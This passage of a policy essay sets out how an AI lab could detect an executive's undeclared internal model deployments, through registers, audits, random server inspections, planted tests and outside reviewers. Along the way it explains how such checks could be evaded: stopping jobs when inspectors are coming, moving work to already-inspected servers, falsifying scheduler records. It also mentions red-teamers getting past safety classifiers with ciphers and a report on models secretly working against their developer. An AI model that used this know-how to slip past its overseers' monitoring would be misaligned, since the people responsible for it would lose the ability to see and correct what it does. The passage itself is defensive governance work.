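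Readers found other problems soon after publication. On the journal's website, a commenter using the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the original formula went wrong for groups that shrink over time. Its curves fell after a peak, as if a secret that had come out could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of the yearly risks over the whole period, written as an integral:

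L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The results for groups of constant size, including the calculation for 20 people, did not change. But at a company, the number of people who know about a project usually grows, because those who leave it still remember it. If a team of 20 replaces five members in its first year, 25 people know.

Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases could not support a general leak rate when one result was more than fifty times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of Grimes's argument about huge conspiracies, which fail even at the lowest rate. But it doesn't help estimate how often small groups succeed, because a rate chosen to be too low will understate their risk of exposure.

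The formula also ignores loyalty and motive, as Grimes acknowledges. A later paper that uses the corrected version, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a person is as likely to leak on the first day as in the tenth year. An executive could make leaks less likely by choosing loyal people and rewarding them. But a member might become more likely to leak after learning what the work was for, or after falling out with the executive over money.

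The FBI case shows how much depends on the people who receive a warning. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. He was already reporting the problem from inside the FBI during most of the six years that Grimes counted as successful secrecy.

Despite the criticism, the formula is still useful for comparing small groups of different sizes. For a small group, L is almost exactly N × t × p, so the chance of a leak doubles if twice as many people must know, whatever the true rate is. This supports dividing permissions among more people. But the formula can't provide a reliable probability for any particular team, and it leaves out discovery by outsiders. A disclosure rule has much more influence over those outsiders, because it can give hundreds of colleagues something to compare with what they see.

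### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Evidence on corporate fraud comes from far more cases than Grimes had. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers in 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

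Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed a little under a quarter of all the frauds. Customers and vendors supplied about a third of the tips. A private AI project might have no customers, but it could have vendors, so the lab should let vendors such as chip-rental companies and staffing agencies use its reporting channel.

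Small groups do commit fraud together and keep it quiet for a while. In the survey, about 31% of cases involved three or more people, and the median loss in those cases was $324,000, compared with $55,000 for a person acting alone. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report, and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines probably have other good controls too, so the hotline may not account for the whole difference.

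People who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32% of such cases). In a shadow team, the supervisor is probably running the project or working for the person who is. A member may also doubt that reporting an executive would achieve anything. Owners and executives who committed fraud received no internal punishment in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for both managers and other employees.

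Account reconciliation exposed far fewer frauds than tips did, but it exposed them sooner, after a median of eight months compared with 12 for tips. This suggests using both. Colleagues can notice things that no one thought to record, and routinely comparing records doesn't require anyone to take a personal risk.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied misconduct closer to an executive's hidden project, since it mostly involved companies misleading their investors. They examined 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, searching about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, regulators outside the financial markets in 13%, the media in 13%, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in 7%.

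These shares depend on who counts as the first to expose a fraud. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because its reporting came earlier. They also note that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the outsiders they credit, so the 17% share for employees may be too low.

Employees had good reason to stay quiet. They stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. 82% of the cases with named employees included a claim that the employee had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't."

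Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. US law offers people who expose fraud against the government a share of the recovered funds. Such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. An executive's private use of a model may not cost the government anything, so a similar reward would need another source of funds.

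These percentages cover only frauds that were found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many remain hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large US listed companies had been Andersen clients. After November 2001 they all had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next scandal. The study compares how often these companies and others were caught for frauds that began before that date.

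Suppose such frauds surfaced at 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest beforehand, ordinary scrutiny was finding at most a third of what closer scrutiny found. The study's actual estimate is about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share of frauds found by ordinary scrutiny is probably lower, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some. The result depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the cases settled before a court could decide whether anyone intended to deceive.

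An executive's hidden AI project would probably be harder to find than the average corporate fraud. Outsiders exposed most of the frauds in the 2009 study, and many of those outsiders relied on published accounts, share prices or regulators' files. Private use of an internal model could leave all of these unchanged, so employees would have to expose a larger share of such projects than they do of ordinary frauds.

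### Agents in place of colleagues

Employees can refuse or report only if the project still needs them. Forethought describes a scenario in which a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The system then follows unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later help someone seize power.

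Forethought published this in April 2025 as a warning about much more capable systems. By late 2026, AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were already doing substantial coding and research work at frontier developers. An executive could benefit from these agents by replacing only the ten people most likely to ask questions, without automating the whole company.

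Agents also reduce the number of people the executive has to ask. If each person has a 10% chance of declining, the chance that at least one declines is 72% when the executive asks 12 people and 19% when the executive asks two. Anyone who declines becomes a witness outside the team, and Grimes's formula would not include them. The 10% is hypothetical, and an executive who knows the candidates well might get fewer refusals.

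The agents that replace those ten people would need little computing power. If each wrote 100 tokens a second, together they would write 1,000. At 200 tokens a second per chip, the slower of the two speeds considered earlier, that would take five chips. They would all fit on one eight-chip server, which only a server-by-server comparison would be likely to reveal.

Secret work is in some ways easier to detect when agents do it instead of people. Agents can leave a complete record of the instructions they received, the files they opened and the commands they ran. A reviewer can search a year of these records in an afternoon, whereas a human accomplice can claim to have forgotten a conversation. But the records help only if the lab keeps them where the executive can't alter them. Unlogged inference therefore becomes more dangerous as agents replace more human colleagues.

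Forethought recommends that developers review records of internal use together with information about each user's role and duties. Reviewers need this context because some misuse looks like ordinary work in a single session and becomes apparent only over many. For example, a request to remove a model's refusals is normal from someone who tests dangerous capabilities, but reviewers should question it if it comes from the chief executive's office.

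Developers can also train agents to refuse some requests. Forethought suggests that agents should not help anyone bypass the company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model, and that they could require approval from several people before doing research that might be either legitimate or harmful. It also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which a system would alert independent people if someone asked it to help with a coup.

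Neither measure replaces a reluctant colleague. An executive may have access to a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse, or may divide a project into tasks that each look harmless. Some alerts will also be false. If the example lab's agents worked through 100,000 tasks a day and raised a false alarm on one in 10,000, someone would have to examine ten false alarms a day. The inventory should state whether each agent can refuse and who receives its alerts. If the alerts go to the executive's own office, staff should treat the agent as if it sent no alerts.

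The lab can also reserve some decisions for people. Forethought proposes that labs keep dividing work between human teams even after AI could do all of it. For a disclosure rule, the most useful decisions to reserve are releasing weights, exempting a server or account from logging, and approving a fine-tuned variant for regular use. An executive would then need several human approvals, no matter how many AI agents did the rest of the work.

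### A register of confidential projects

The deployment inventory lists models, so it may miss a team that hasn't started using one or that uses one under a vague entry. A separate register could list teams, with an entry for every confidential project giving a number, a sponsor, a headcount range, the departments its members came from, an expiry date and a reviewer. If the project used AI, the entry would also give its inventory entry numbers. Only the reviewers would see the project's other details, as with sealed inventory entries.

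The register should include confidential projects that supposedly involve no AI. Otherwise a sponsor could keep a team off it by saying the team does not use a model, and no one outside could check.

Reviewers can compare the register with the payroll:

staff unaccounted for = payroll − ordinary teams − registered projects − long-term leave

At the example lab, this might be 3,000 − 2,690 − 190 − 105 = 15. Even a gap this small is worth checking, because people are much easier to count than chip-hours. The 15 will usually be new employees or people moving between teams, and their managers can confirm this in a day.

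A more careful executive would leave everyone in their old job on paper and ask for a third of their time. The payroll comparison would then find nothing, so reviewers would need other records:

- Reporting lines can reveal people whose official manager no longer assigns or judges their work. A reviewer could ask managers each quarter whether anyone on their team spends more than a day a week on work they can't see. The project number should be enough of an answer.
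- Access rights can reveal a group that matches no known team. If seven people from four departments are the only ones who can use a particular fine-tuned model, they may be fixing a fault together, or they may be a project that nobody registered.
- Pay records can reveal bonuses that an executive approved for people outside the executive's own department.

Some of these comparisons could harm the people the rule relies on. Seven employees from four departments who share a private folder might be preparing a complaint about the chief executive. The reviewers should therefore look only at access to models, servers, weights and budgets, not at private messages or ordinary documents. The chief executive's staff should not be able to run the comparisons or see the results before the reviewers have checked them.

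None of this would expose an executive who works with one assistant, because the assistant already reports to the executive, appears on the payroll and has a reason for unusual access. To detect a team of two, the lab has to rely on its records of computing use and model weights.

### Interviews, expiry dates and secrecy agreements

A reviewer can learn a lot from members of a registered project if the reviewer doesn't work for its sponsor. The board's audit committee or the staff could appoint the reviewer for a fixed term that the chief executive can't cut short. The reviewer would pick two members at random each quarter and ask them separately what the project does, which models it uses and who else works on it. If the project's register entry lists eight people and the two members together name eleven, the entry is wrong or out of date.

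Choosing interviewees at random also protects them. If the reviewer interviewed only those who asked to talk, the sponsor would know whom to blame when the reviewer asked a difficult question. With 40 confidential projects and half an hour for each interview, the interviews would take 40 hours a quarter.

Rotating staff can bring new witnesses into a project. Some banks require employees in sensitive posts to take leave so that someone else does their work and may notice anything they have been hiding. Only 27% of the organisations in the ACFE survey had rules on job rotation or mandatory leave. The example lab would benefit most from rotating the administrators who can exempt servers or accounts from logging. Project leaders could object that a replacement would learn the project's secrets, but the lab could choose the replacement from a small group the reviewer has already approved.

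Each entry should expire after six months unless the reviewer renews it. When a project ends, the sponsor should add a sentence saying what it delivered and where its members went. Former members can then tell whether the project really ended. If a colleague still leaves every Thursday to work on a project recorded as closed in March, former members have a specific reason to ask the reviewer about it.

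Secrecy agreements can undermine all of this if members believe they may not talk to the reviewer. The lab should use one standard agreement stating that members may always confirm to the reviewer that a project exists, who works on it and which models it uses. This would add to any legal protection for whistleblowers. The lab should also promise not to enforce any project agreement not listed in the register. An executive could still pressure people into signing a private agreement, but each signed agreement would be a record of a request the executive had no right to make.

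The number of agreements is worth checking. If the legal department has issued 31 for a project limited to 20 people, some signatories may have left, or the project may be larger than recorded in its entry.

### When secrecy is legitimate

Most confidential projects at a frontier developer probably have nothing to do with misuse, and a badly designed register could damage them. Acquisitions are the easiest to accommodate because companies already keep lists of who knows about a deal, and European Union market-abuse rules require listed companies to record who has inside information and when they received it. Recording the number of people who know about a deal in an internal register would reveal little, as long as the entry did not name the target or list departments that would identify it.

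Unreleased products are harder, because the size of a team can reveal how important a product is. A competitor that learned a project had grown from 20 people to 200 could guess that a launch was near. As with sealed inventory entries, it helps to show staff broad ranges and reviewers exact numbers, and the lab could update the ranges only once a quarter.

Security investigations are the only projects that the lab should sometimes hide completely from staff. If the lab suspects an employee of spying, a new register entry for a five-person investigation could warn the suspect. The investigators could immediately register it with two outside reviewers, and staff would see the entry after 90 days or when the investigation ended. An executive might use this exception to hide a private project, so the number of delayed entries should always be visible to all staff. The lab should also not let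 the executive's office open an investigation alone, because the suspect could be a colleague who reported that office.

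## Auditing and testing a system that executives themselves run

Checks on a chief executive usually depend on people who work for that executive. At the example lab, the chief executive appoints the people who run the scheduler and the logs, can demand the highest level of access to both, and approves the auditor's fee. An executive with something to hide could therefore weaken several checks at once.

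In the ACFE survey, frauds by owners and executives went undetected for a median of 23 months, compared with 14 months for managers and eight for other employees. Investigators blamed 20% of the executives' frauds mainly on someone overriding a control and 28% on a lack of controls. A developer should therefore close the gaps in its rules before addressing how an executive might break them.

### How financial auditors look for management override

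The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud, requires auditors of company accounts to test for management override in every audit, even if they have no reason to suspect it, because executives can alter records themselves or direct employees to do so, often in unpredictable ways. The international standard, ISA 240, takes the same approach. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk whatever they think of the company's managers.

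An AI developer should also presume the risk. Testing the chief executive's permissions every quarter protects staff in the same way as random interviews, because neither reveals whether anyone has complained.

The US auditing standard requires three tests for management override of controls, and auditors also vary their work so that managers can't predict it. These practices all have fairly close equivalents at an AI developer.

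| What a financial auditor does | What an auditor of an AI developer could do |
|---|---|
| Examines journal entries, the individual changes to a company's accounts, and late adjustments | Examines manual changes to the inventory, scheduler rules, logging and permissions |
| Compares last year's estimates with what happened, to look for bias | Compares the computing limits and end dates in old inventory entries with actual use |
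| Asks whether large, unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose | Asks the same about model licences, free trials and transfers of weights to outside companies |
| Varies the timing and place of tests, sometimes without notice | Inspects servers and interviews staff without notice |

The PCAOB lists warning signs for journal entries, such as a seldom-used account, a missing explanation, or an author who doesn't normally make entries. An auditor could look for similar signs in manual changes to permissions and logging. Suppose the example lab's staff make 4,000 such changes in a quarter, and the eight usual administrators make 3,960 of them. The auditor could review the other 40 individually, starting with, for example, an unexplained change that an executive's assistant made on a Sunday.

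The auditor also has to know that the list of 4,000 changes is complete. The IAASB requires evidence that the list of journal entries is complete, and US auditors must also look at adjustments made without a formal entry. At the lab, an administrator might change a server's settings directly, without going through the scheduler. The auditor should take the current settings from a sample of servers and trace each one back to a recorded change.

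Comparing old estimates with results works because honest estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One trial that runs for five months instead of six weeks means little. But if every trial sponsored by the chief executive's office overran and other departments' trials didn't, the auditor should ask what the extra time was for.

The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether an unusual transaction is overly complex, involves a related party the company had not disclosed, or depends on a partner that couldn't pay without the company's help. Licensing an unreleased model to a fifteen-person company owned by the chief executive's friend might meet all three descriptions. Auditors should also find out whether executives discussed the deal with the board.

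The lab can't leave this work to its existing financial auditors, who look for misstatements large enough to matter to investors. A private project on one server, at $11,520 a month, would be far too small. Financial auditors also rarely check whether documents are authentic, and according to Bramwell, in *PCAOB Puts Spotlight on Journal Entries in Latest 'Audit Focus'*, the regulator's staff still find many deficiencies in how auditors perform the required tests of journal entries. An auditor of a disclosure rule would need separate instructions under which any undeclared deployment counts, however little it costs.

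### How often top executives are involved

The best-known figures on executives and accounting fraud come from *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2010), a study of 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1998 and 2007. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues wrote it for COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%, up from 83% in COSO's study of 1987 to 1997.

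Newer figures are similar, though they measure slightly different things. Papakroni's *Fraud Characteristics and SEC Enforcements Against Independent Auditors* (2025) examined 196 SEC fraud cases and found that about 65% involved a chief executive, chief operating officer or president. That count leaves out finance chiefs, so it is more comparable to COSO's 72% than to its 89%. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* (2025), about 67% of the individuals in the SEC's accounting and auditing actions in the 2024 fiscal year were chief executives or finance chiefs at the time. Cornerstone counted people instead of cases, and there were only 37.

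The SEC's choice of targets probably raises all these numbers. The Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *Mitigating the Risk of Common Fraud Schemes* (2021) quotes former SEC head Mary Jo White as saying the agency should charge individuals "as high up as the evidence takes us". The SEC's cases are also allegations, and most of the accused in the Collaboration's sample settled without admitting or denying them.

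In the ACFE survey, by contrast, owners and executives committed only 16% of frauds. Most of those frauds were theft and corruption, which people at any level can commit, while the SEC cases behind COSO's figures concern false accounts, which senior executives approve. An inventory with a missing entry is more like false accounts than theft, so COSO's figures are probably the better guide to who would be responsible, though they don't show how many executives would leave entries out.

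### Who can change the logs, and who can dismiss them

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both do something improper and remove the record of it. For computing logs, a developer has to decide who may change the logging, who holds copies of the logs, and who can fire the people in either role.

Suppose the example lab's infrastructure team controls the logging settings and its security team keeps a second copy of the logs. If both teams report to the chief technology officer, that one person can tell the first team to switch off a log and the second to delete its copy. A reviewer can test any such separation of duties by following the two reporting lines upwards until they meet. Whoever is at that point can defeat it. In most companies all reporting lines meet at the chief executive, so at least one of the two has to lead outside the company's management.

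The lab should require an independent auditor to approve any exemption from logging, just as it should require outside approval for changes to the scheduler's rules. In an emergency, the infrastructure team could act first and explain within a day. Software would copy each log within a minute to storage owned by the auditor, where the lab's administrators could add records but not delete any. Spies could also target this outside copy, so the auditor should receive full token totals and job records but only fingerprints of the text.

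The auditor's own position needs as much care, because a lab that can quietly drop its auditor has an easy way to end an awkward investigation. Beasley and colleagues found that 26% of companies accused of fraud changed auditors between their last honest accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of similar companies over the same period. Some of those auditors may have resigned, and a company may change auditors for ordinary reasons such as cost.

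A committee of the board could appoint the auditor for three years and pay the whole fee in advance into an account that management can't access. Ending the contract early would require a vote by the committee and a written reason sent to all staff. A new auditor should also question the old one, as happens in financial auditing. There, an outgoing auditor may have a duty to disclose possible fraud if its successor asks. If the chief executive controls enough votes to replace the board, the committee isn't independent, and the staff or a regulator would have to choose the auditor.

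As with approvals for fine-tuned models, the lab should require outside approval only for the most important changes, in this case those that could hide a deployment. Its engineers could make other changes as usual.

### Random inspection

An inspector who arrives without notice doesn't need the lab's logs to be honest. She picks a server, takes a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, reads the instructions the model has received, and compares them with the inventory entry for the job. If inspectors check a fraction f of the servers each week, the chance that they find a project on s servers within w weeks is very nearly:

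chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − f)^(s × w)

Suppose they inspect 125 of the example lab's 12,500 servers each week, so f is 0.01. The chance of finding a single hidden server within a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. For a project on 16 servers, the chance of discovery within twelve weeks is 1 − 0.99^192, or about 85%. For the private project that uses 1% of the lab's chips, on 125 servers, it is about 72% in the first week. At 20 minutes per server, the inspections would take about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job.

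These figures assume that the draw is random, nobody at the lab gets a warning, and the inspectors can recognise undeclared work.

A fresh random draw from the whole fleet each week is harder to evade than working through the fleet without repeats, which would take 100 weeks. Avoiding repeats raises the chance of finding a project that stays on one server from 41% to 52% in a year. But an executive who knew which servers the inspectors had already visited could move the project to one of them, where it would be safe until the next round. With a fresh draw every week, the inspectors could return to any server, so moving the project wouldn't make it less likely to be found.

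The lab also needs to know that the inspectors aren't choosing servers to please someone. Before the draw, the inspectors could pick a secret number and put its fingerprint in the append-only log. Software would combine that number with one nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery, to produce the list of servers. Only the inspectors could work out the list before the inspection. Afterwards they would publish the secret number so that anyone could confirm they had inspected the servers on the list.

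Even ten minutes' warning could ruin an inspection, since stopping a job doesn't take long. If the inspectors hand over a list of 125 servers on Monday and finish on Friday, they will learn very little about the servers they visit on Friday. They should name each server only when they are ready to examine it.

The weakest assumption is that inspectors will recognise undeclared work when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding the single server in a year falls from 41% to 23%, and the chance of finding the 16-server project in twelve weeks falls from 85% to 62%. A project that runs three hours a day would be absent from the server's memory during seven-eighths of visits, which would reduce the 41% chance to about 6%. Inspectors should therefore also check the server's stored files and recent power use. Even then, they may see nothing wrong with private requests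 to a listed model.

Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a hidden server by concentrating on the riskiest machines. Suppose 25 of the 125 weekly inspections go to the 200 servers that the lab's scheduler doesn't control. Inspectors would then have an 80% chance of finding a single hidden server in that group within twelve weeks, while their chance of finding one elsewhere within a year would fall from 41% to about 35%. That is a good tradeoff as long as they keep visiting the rest of the fleet.

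Surprise audits have a good record against ordinary fraud. In the ACFE survey, frauds lasted a median of eight months at organisations that used them and 16 months at those that didn't, the largest difference for any of the 18 controls examined. Only 44% of the organisations used surprise audits. As with hotlines, part of the difference may be due to other good controls at the organisations that used them.

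### How Volkswagen passed its tests

In the best-known case of a company defeating an official test, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the US government's emissions test from signs such as the car's speed, the length of the drive and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

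In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the California regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted using software to cheat the laboratory tests in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its new models without a proper explanation.

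Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the cars, because it measured them accurately under conditions that the software could recognise. The road measurements worked because the software treated them as ordinary driving and the engineers didn't depend on Volkswagen for their data. Volkswagen also could not plausibly blame the measuring equipment, because the third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the same kinds of road.

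Inspections of an AI developer could be just as easy to detect. If inspectors always log in with the same account, or ask the same manager for access an hour earlier, anyone running a hidden job can tell when to stop it. The inspectors should compare each server's power use during a visit with its use in the hours before and after, using a meter that the lab's administrators don't control. A server that goes idle once as the inspectors arrive could be a coincidence, but if it happens on five visits in a row, they should find out who knew they were coming. They should also inspect some servers whose work they already know, for the same reason that it helped to test the BMW.

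### Planted tests

A lab that finds no off-books deployments for two years may have none, or its checks may not work. Someone with the authority to do so can help find out which is true by planting a harmless undeclared deployment and seeing whether anyone finds it. Airports test their security staff in a similar way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

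At the example lab, a planted test could work as follows:

1. The outside auditor writes down what the test will run, on which servers and until what date, and puts a fingerprint of this note in the append-only log.
2. A tester starts a model on those servers without an inventory entry. The model does useless work and has no access to real data.
3. The auditor records when anyone notices, which check exposed the test, and whom they told.
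4. On the end date the auditor stops the test, publishes the note and tells staff the result.

A genuine test would have a note whose fingerprint was recorded before the test began, so an executive caught with a real off-books deployment could not pass it off as a test. As few people as possible should know about a test in advance, and the chief executive should not be one of them.

The lab should score the tests separately by type. Suppose it runs twelve in a year:

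| Planted deployment | Tests | Found within 12 weeks | Reported to an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen servers with no listed job | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One server with no listed job | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model under a listed model's name | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The lab found eight of the twelve overall but did badly on fine-tuned models. The last column shows that in one test a colleague noticed the server and told only his own manager, who did nothing. In a real case, that manager might have been part of the project.

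Twelve tests can't establish a precise detection rate. A lab that finds 78% of such deployments would still find all twelve about one time in twenty, so a perfect year doesn't rule out a system that misses many deployments. The auditor should also count false alarms, because reviewers who reported every server as suspicious would find every test but their reports would be useless.

An executive's authority is the hardest thing to imitate in a test. With the board's permission, a tester could ask an administrator, in the chief executive's name, to exempt an account from logging. The administrator should insist on the normal approval or report the request. Because the test deceives employees about an order from their boss, it could damage trust if the lab ran it often or punished people who complied. The auditor should report only how many administrators refused, without names, and explain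 the test afterwards to everyone tested.

A planted test also covers only what its designers thought of. If they always use idle servers in the same building, the lab's staff will get good at finding undeclared work there. Different people should design the tests each year, and the auditor should give them any real cases the lab has missed.

### When one executive can disable several checks

Suppose the lab has three checks, and each has a 60% chance of exposing a certain project. If the checks are independent, all three miss it with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the lab has about a 94% chance of finding it. That calculation fails if the same person can disable all three. Let d be the probability that an executive does so:

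chance of finding the project = (1 − d) × (1 − 0.4³)

If d is 50%, the chance of finding the project falls to about 47%. Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps. Even with ten instead of three, the chance would be no more than 50%, because the executive could switch off all ten. Adding one check that the executive can't reach would raise the chance to about 63%, even if that check would find the project only 30% of the time.

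The 50% figure is invented, and no one has the data to replace it with a real number. The comparison is still useful for deciding where to spend money, because a poor check run by an outsider can be worth more than several good ones run by the chief executive's staff.

Checks can also fail together without anyone switching them off. The lab's unexplained residual and its server-by-server comparison both use the scheduler's records, so one false record could make both wrong. In 7% of the ACFE cases, the perpetrator had forced or altered an account reconciliation, a comparison that should have exposed the fraud.

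People can also supply false evidence. The PCAOB warns that several employees may give an auditor the same misleading explanation, and that an outside company may confirm something untrue. Papakroni found that in 62% of cases, the SEC described the fraud as concealed from the auditor. If three of the chief executive's assistants agree about what a server was doing, the auditor should treat their accounts as roughly one piece of evidence.

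To find such weaknesses, a designer can record who runs each check, where its data comes from, who receives the results and who can dismiss those people. If two checks share any of these, one person may be able to defeat both. The auditor could test this by planting a deployment, arranging for the scheduler's records of it to be wrong, and seeing whether any other check still finds it.

### What outside reviewers have been allowed to examine

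AI developers have begun to give outsiders internal access, though so far mainly to study dangerous models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes several such arrangements from 2025 and 2026. In the most relevant one, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities.

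Rein's work is close to a planted test, since he was looking for things the company's monitoring would miss. But a reviewer looking for an executive's private project would ask different questions, such as which accounts are exempt from monitoring and who approved the exemptions. His test also covered only some of the systems. That is reasonable for finding technical flaws, but an executive could hide a project in any system the reviewer was not allowed to see.

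METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, an assessment of whether its models might secretly work against it. Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Existing documents are better evidence than ones written for a reviewer, because their authors didn't know who would read them. But Anthropic still decided which documents to share, so a reviewer with this kind of access can test an argument in a report but can't show that a list of deployments is complete.

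Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of their classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests. The testers found ways to get past the classifiers, including disguising requests in a cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This shows that developers can share sensitive systems with outsiders when they expect to benefit, but they have less reason to invite someone to investigate their own chief executive.

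Reviewers don't always control what they publish, either. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report because it drew on sensitive information. A company may have good reason to remove trade secrets, but if the report were about its executives, the same right would let them remove the findings.

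None of these reviewers appears to have checked whether a developer had left a deployment off its internal list. To do that, they would need to choose servers from the whole fleet without notice, read the loading logs and job records directly, and speak to staff without a manager present. The contract should let the company ask for trade secrets to be removed but give the final decision to someone outside its management. It should also let the reviewers tell all staff, without the company's approval, if anyone refuses them access to a server.

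## What happens when a gap is found

Finding an off-books deployment protects nobody if the finder tells only the executive responsible for it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Shortly before the report appeared, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and held back its newest one over safety concerns. By the newspaper's account, employees had found the problem, but the people they told could ignore them.

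Most employees who find something wrong will probably tell someone inside the company first. *Call on AI Companies* (2025), a campaign post by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes that three-quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise their concerns internally. It describes two common failures: the report goes to the managers involved, who then intimidate the employee, or to a personnel department that doesn't understand it. One insider expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

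California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower monthly, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. But if an employee accuses only the finance chief, the chief executive still sees the report, even if the chief executive gave the orders. A disclosure rule should send findings to people who do not work for any executive and who can stop a workload themselves.

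### A response that needs no one's permission

At the example lab, the response could work as follows:

1. When a check finds an unlisted model or a residual above the alarm level, software blocks deletion of the related logs, weights and encrypted requests, and confirms that the auditor has a copy of the job records.
2. A reviewer asks the responsible team for an explanation. The team has two working days to explain a particular server or model. The lab has ten to explain a residual, because the answer may be spread across many teams' records.
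3. The reviewer can close the case if the explanation matches a record made before the question, such as a repair ticket. Someone outside the chief executive's control must agree, and the reason goes into the append-only log.
4. If the case is still open at the deadline, software notifies elected staff representatives, the independent directors and a regulator.
5. The scheduler suspends the workload and saves the contents of the servers' memory. Restarting it requires approval from an independent director and an outside reviewer.
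6. The independent directors appoint an investigator, who reports to all three groups within 30 days.

Preserving the logs comes first, because asking about the gap would warn anyone who might delete them. Notice of the gap goes out unless someone closes the case, so an executive can't stop it by delaying a meeting or ignoring an email. The notice should give the location, size and dates of the unexplained work but not the text of any request, since the work may be legitimately secret.

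The three groups have different weaknesses. Independent directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they may lose a confrontation with one, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Staff representatives understand the work but can't give orders. A regulator can have legal powers that the others lack, but there may not yet be a regulator responsible for this kind of finding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents and allows it to review reports from the public, but an off-books deployment would not usually meet the law's definition of such an incident. Until a law gives a regulator this job, the lab could notify its outside auditor instead.

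Suspending one eight-chip server for a week by mistake would cost the lab only $2,688 at $2 per chip-hour. Suspending a model that customers or security staff depend on could do real harm, so the reviewers should be able to let it run for another 48 hours with full logging. If the gap is a residual, there is nothing to suspend until someone finds the servers responsible, so the missed deadline should trigger unannounced inspections.

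Destroying the evidence can be a more serious offence than the original deployment. Under a 2002 US law, anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a current or expected federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. The law also applies to private companies, so the lab has a reason to tell staff about it in writing as soon as it knows that a federal agency may take an interest.

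### How often the alarm would be wrong

Suppose the lab calculates its residual every week instead of every month. If the measurement errors are random, they cancel out less over seven days than over thirty, so the standard error rises from 500 chips to about 1,035. With normally distributed errors, an honest lab would exceed two standard errors in 2.28% of weeks:

false alarms per year = 52 × 0.0228 ≈ 1.2

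At three standard errors, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.135% a week, or one every 14 years. The lab could also divide its fleet into 50 clusters of 2,000 chips and test each separately. If the clusters' errors are independent, each cluster has a standard error of about 146 chips.

| Weekly check | Alarm level | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, two standard errors | 2,070 chips | 1.2 |
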